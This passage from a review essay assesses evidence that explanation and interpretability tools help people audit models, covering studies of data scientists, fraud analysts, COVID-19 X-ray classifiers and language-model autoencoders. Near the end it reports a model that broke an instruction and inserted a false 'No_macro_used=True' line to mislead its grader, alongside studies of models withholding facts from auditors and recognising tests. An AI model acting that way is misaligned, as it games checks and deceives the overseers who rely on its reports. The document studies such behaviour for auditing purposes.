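That is much better than the tools did in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that an explanation in words can state a cause directly, such as that the patient's age was decisive. The predictors were also weaker than Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have had more to learn. Hong and Roth found that explanations from older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger one gained less mainly because it already did well without explanations. Their study is the only direct evidence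 here that such explanations help people.

But most of the benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. Another model with only the question and the answer could therefore provide roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The remaining tenth matters most to an auditor, because it may contain information that only the model itself could provide.

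Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained models to predict the effects of edits. A model trained on data about itself did no better than a different model trained on the same data. They tested two small models on predictions instead of explanations, so their result doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues' result, but it suggests that any advantage is fragile. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. Those explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong.

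The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a broader objection. It argues that the faithfulness of models' explanations of themselves is questionable and that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit them, partly because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues checked how much this randomness mattered for two models. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 78% for one model and 91% for the other, while the explanations achieved about 35% for both. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the explanations' shortfall from 100%.

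For auditors, the failures matter more than the reassuring average. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The explanation left out the influence of gender, which an auditor would want to know about.

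Mayne and colleagues found no general tendency for models to conceal social bias. When models judged people's incomes, for example, their explanations were no more misleading about the influence of sex or race than about other details. But these models had no particular reason to misreport why they had given an answer, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the benefit would remain if a model had such a reason. The models in AuditBench would be a hard test because they were trained to withhold the one fact the auditor was looking for.

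## What is known about finding defects in deployed models?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could mark an auditor's answers because they had planted the defect themselves. Nobody has a full list of the defects in a deployed model. If the knee engineer spends a week on her classifier and finds nothing wrong, she can't tell whether the classifier is sound or she missed something. Nobody can calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate without knowing which models are defective.

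She would also have evidence besides the heatmaps. She could compare the classifier's accuracy at different hospitals, ask how the hospitals collected the X-rays, or show the classifier's mistakes to a radiologist. If she then found the tag, it would be hard to tell how much the heatmaps had helped.

People rarely publish searches that find no defects. Suppose 50 engineers use heatmaps to examine classifiers that rely on shortcuts, and the five who find a shortcut each publish a paper. Readers would see five successes and no failures, although the success rate was 10%. Published discoveries can show that people find real defects with the help of explanations, but not how often they succeed.

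### Data scientists and everyday data problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce ordinary practice by first interviewing six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their work. They then planted those problems in a study that used a dataset about people's incomes. Chen and colleagues took their data-bug task from this study.

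Kaur and colleagues gave eleven data scientists the data, a trained model, an explanation tool and a short tutorial. Six used a GAM and five used SHAP. The participants explored on their own and then answered ten questions, six of them about the planted problems. The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any request for more testing.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
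| --- | --- | --- |
| Data out of date | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to diagnose errors | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |
| Missing values | Replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
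| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employment three different names | 1 of 11 |

The two problems that most people noticed hardly required an explanation tool. The answer to the question about 1994 data was nearly obvious from its wording, and the right answer about the 20 errors was that they were too few to learn much from. Participants noticed the other four problems in only 11 of 44 possible cases (25%), even though a question had directed them to the right feature.

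Even so, on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. One participant saw the jump at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart showed the problem accurately, but the participant mistook it for a fact about incomes.

Every participant had a tool and flawed data, so the study can't show whether the tools helped or how often they would cause false alarms.

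Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and tools. The survey measured both how accurately people read the charts and whether they became suspicious of the data or model, so it comes unusually close to testing a comprehension score against defect detection. People using the GAM read the charts significantly more accurately than people using SHAP, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they voiced suspicions or in how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Few people in either group voiced any suspicion, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

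This model was flawed, so a lower rating of its readiness for deployment was a better judgement. People who did better on the comprehension test, which measured how accurately they read the charts, gave lower ratings after the researchers allowed for experience and confidence. The coefficient was −0.01. If accuracy was in percentage points, as the size of the other coefficients suggests, someone who read every chart correctly would give a rating about one point lower, out of seven, than someone who read none correctly. People who thought the explanations more reasonable gave the model higher ratings.

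This evidence is still only suggestive, because Kaur and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance and a low rating doesn't show that someone had found a planted problem. About two-thirds of participants gave ratings above the midpoint. Some participants saw explanations with scrambled feature names, which made the least important features look the most important, but their ratings were not significantly lower.

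### Professional fraud analysts

The fraud analysts whom Chen and Talwalkar describe had also taken part in an earlier experiment, whose results appeared more favorable to explanations. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional analysts to review online purchases that a retailer's deployed model had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the transaction, then the transaction with the model's score, and finally both with the six features that had most influenced the score. LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees) identified these features.

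Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts in a more realistic setting. Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, as in practice, instead of the 50% used by Jesus and colleagues. Analysts could also pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. Two new conditions used fake explanations that listed random or irrelevant features.

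| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: time | 2022: accuracy | 2022: time | 2022: revenue lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 67 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 s | 80.9% | 66 s | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 s | 83.2% | 58 s | 11.6% |
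| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62 s | 9.7% |

In the first experiment, seeing the model's score made analysts faster but less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made them both faster and more accurate. Adding real explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and fake explanations did about as well. The two experiments' findings on explanations differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues imply. They describe the benefit in the first experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference between showing explanations with the score and showing the score alone.

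An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, which is better than any result in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose, shown in the last column. They assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the transaction and a wrongly blocked purchase costs 0.8 times its value. None of the explanations significantly changed the share of revenue lost.

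Analysts' confidence was a bad guide to which explanation to use. They felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, which had the highest estimated loss. They were less confident with the fake explanations than with the real ones, so they could evidently tell them apart, but this did not improve their decisions. There were only three analysts, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, so some of these differences may be due to practice.

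The analysts were judging purchases, not the model. One analyst said in an interview that they stopped using the explanations when the explanations didn't make sense, and got through the transactions much faster. This is reasonable for someone with a queue of purchases to review, but an explanation that makes no sense may be the first sign that the model is using a shortcut, and the analyst only ignored it.

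### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

Explanations have also helped researchers find shortcuts that nobody had planted. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the methods of several published papers. The images of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, and those of other patients from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources could serve as a shortcut.

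The investigation had four main steps.

1. The researchers tested the classifiers on X-rays from Spain, where they lost half of their predictive performance.
2. They checked other possible reasons for the drop. Simpler models did no better, and neither did a stricter definition of a positive case.
3. They computed heatmaps, which often marked the lungs but also the letters that show which side of the patient is which, the edges of the image and the shoulders. They also trained a program to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the letters and the borders.
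4. They edited the images. Swapping the letters between positive and negative X-rays changed the classifiers' outputs more than swapping random patches did. Moving the shoulder region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

The test on Spanish X-rays revealed the problem without any explanations, but not its cause. The explanations suggested possible causes, and the edits confirmed them. The edits were necessary because a heatmap can mark a tag that the model ignores, as Adebayo and colleagues later showed.

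The researchers might have thought of the letters anyway, since they knew of earlier work in which a classifier had used text on X-rays. The shoulders are a better example of what explanations can add, because fewer people would think of testing them. The Spanish data also had the difference in patients' positions, so a classifier could use it and still do well there. A test at a new hospital can therefore miss this kind of shortcut.

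DeGrave and colleagues make a strong case that explanations can contribute to a real discovery. But they had no comparison team without heatmaps, so it is unknown how much the heatmaps contributed. They also rebuilt the classifiers from published methods and did not examine any that a hospital was using.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check COVID-19 X-ray datasets for shortcuts without using explanations. Its "detectives" are classifiers that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones, a model trained on that dataset could use the same property as a shortcut. The check found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one dataset and neither in three others. Heatmaps would be poorly suited to finding these shortcuts because sharpness and contrast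 affect the whole image. But someone has to think of a property before training a detective for it, and a positive result doesn't show that any particular model uses the shortcut.

### Debugging language models

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used a natural-language autoencoder while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In this tool, one language model describes an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

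Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the tool's descriptions referred to Russian before anything in the prompt had plausibly suggested it. The prompt later mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They suspected that some training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and later found such data. The tool therefore helped the researchers find the cause of a real defect, and the training data provided independent evidence of that cause.

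Karvonen and colleagues found no improvement from the same tool in predicting the effects of edits. They also doubt that anyone needed it to think of the cause of this behaviour. They described the behaviour and three others from the same paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes. Each model listed its five best guesses, and the researchers repeated this ten times.

| Behaviour | Reported cause | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: in first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: in first three |
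| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in the wrong language | Badly matched training data | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result | Had already worked out the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | Plans the rhyme in advance | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keeps returning to a wrong answer | Memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

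The models usually guessed the cause, which is good evidence that these causes were not very surprising. But there are only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced what they included. Karvonen and colleagues chose models trained before the 2026 paper came out, so the models could not have read it. They could still have known about the couplet, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were repeating a published result from an earlier Claude model.

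The tool could also have saved time by pointing to one guess, because searching a large body of training data for mismatched languages takes effort. Neither paper measured how long the diagnosis would have taken without the tool.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their explanation tool in the calculator case, to find out whether Claude had planned to deceive the user. They had rigged the calculator to return 492 when the answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. That behaviour alone could not settle the question. The explanation tool's descriptions mentioned deception only at the answer, not before it, so the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the conflict but had not planned a deception. A second method, which traces how internal features influence the output, confirmed that Claude had worked out 491 in advance.

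In both cases, the tool helped to diagnose a defect that people had already noticed. Anyone can see an answer in the wrong language, and automated tests of behaviour had revealed the ignored calculator results. Karvonen and colleagues accept that such tools may also be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations for anything unusual, which would be closer to finding an unknown defect.

### Questions without an answer key

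Developers also use these tools on questions that nobody can check directly. Karvonen and colleagues point to the system cards of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are Anthropic's published reports on the models' abilities and risks. For these reports, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model recognised a test, reasoned about its grader or had negative emotions without expressing them. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic mostly hedges in the cards about how far to trust the results.

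Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeat an example from the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The tool's descriptions referred to misleading a grader. A careful reader of the script could have found both the macro and the false statement without the tool. The tool added a possible motive, which no one can confirm directly.

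Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the tool indirectly by varying how likely Claude Opus 4.6 was to take a conversation for a test, for instance by making the scenario more realistic. The signs of test recognition in the tool's output rose and fell as predicted, even in conversations where the model almost never mentioned a test. A tool that responded only to test-like wording would also have passed some of these checks. The researchers partly addressed this by also steering the model's activations, which leaves the wording unchanged.

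They took descriptions at 50 random points in each conversation and counted the conversation if any of them indicated that the model recognised a test. If each description had an independent 1% chance of indicating this by mistake, about 39% of conversations would be counted even if the model never recognised a test. The comparison with ordinary conversations, which showed fewer signs of test recognition, is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

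The tool's automatic score offers little reassurance. It measures how accurately the second language model rebuilds the activations:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

As training raised this score, the descriptions conveyed more correct information in five tests, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more extreme result with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. An autoencoder whose training began with implausible statements ended up with nearly the same rebuilding accuracy as the others, so a developer could hardly have told from the score alone that 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

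### Linking scores to defects in use

None of the studies discussed here links a standard explanation score to defects that people found in a deployed model. A dedicated search might find such a study, since reports on deployed models are scattered across medicine, finance and other fields.

To establish whether explanation scores predict how well people find defects in deployed models, an organisation would have to record every audit, including those that found nothing, along with the tools the auditors used and those tools' scores. It would then have to wait for other evidence of defects the auditors had missed, such as failures at new hospitals. Some defects would never be discovered, so the proportion that auditors found would remain uncertain.

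Two teams working separately could roughly estimate how many defects they have both missed. Suppose one team finds six defects in a model and the other finds four, two of which the first team also found. The first team has found half of the second team's defects. If it found half of all the defects, there are about 12, and the two teams together have missed about four. But teams that use the same heatmaps will tend to miss the same defects, which would make the true total higher than this estimate.
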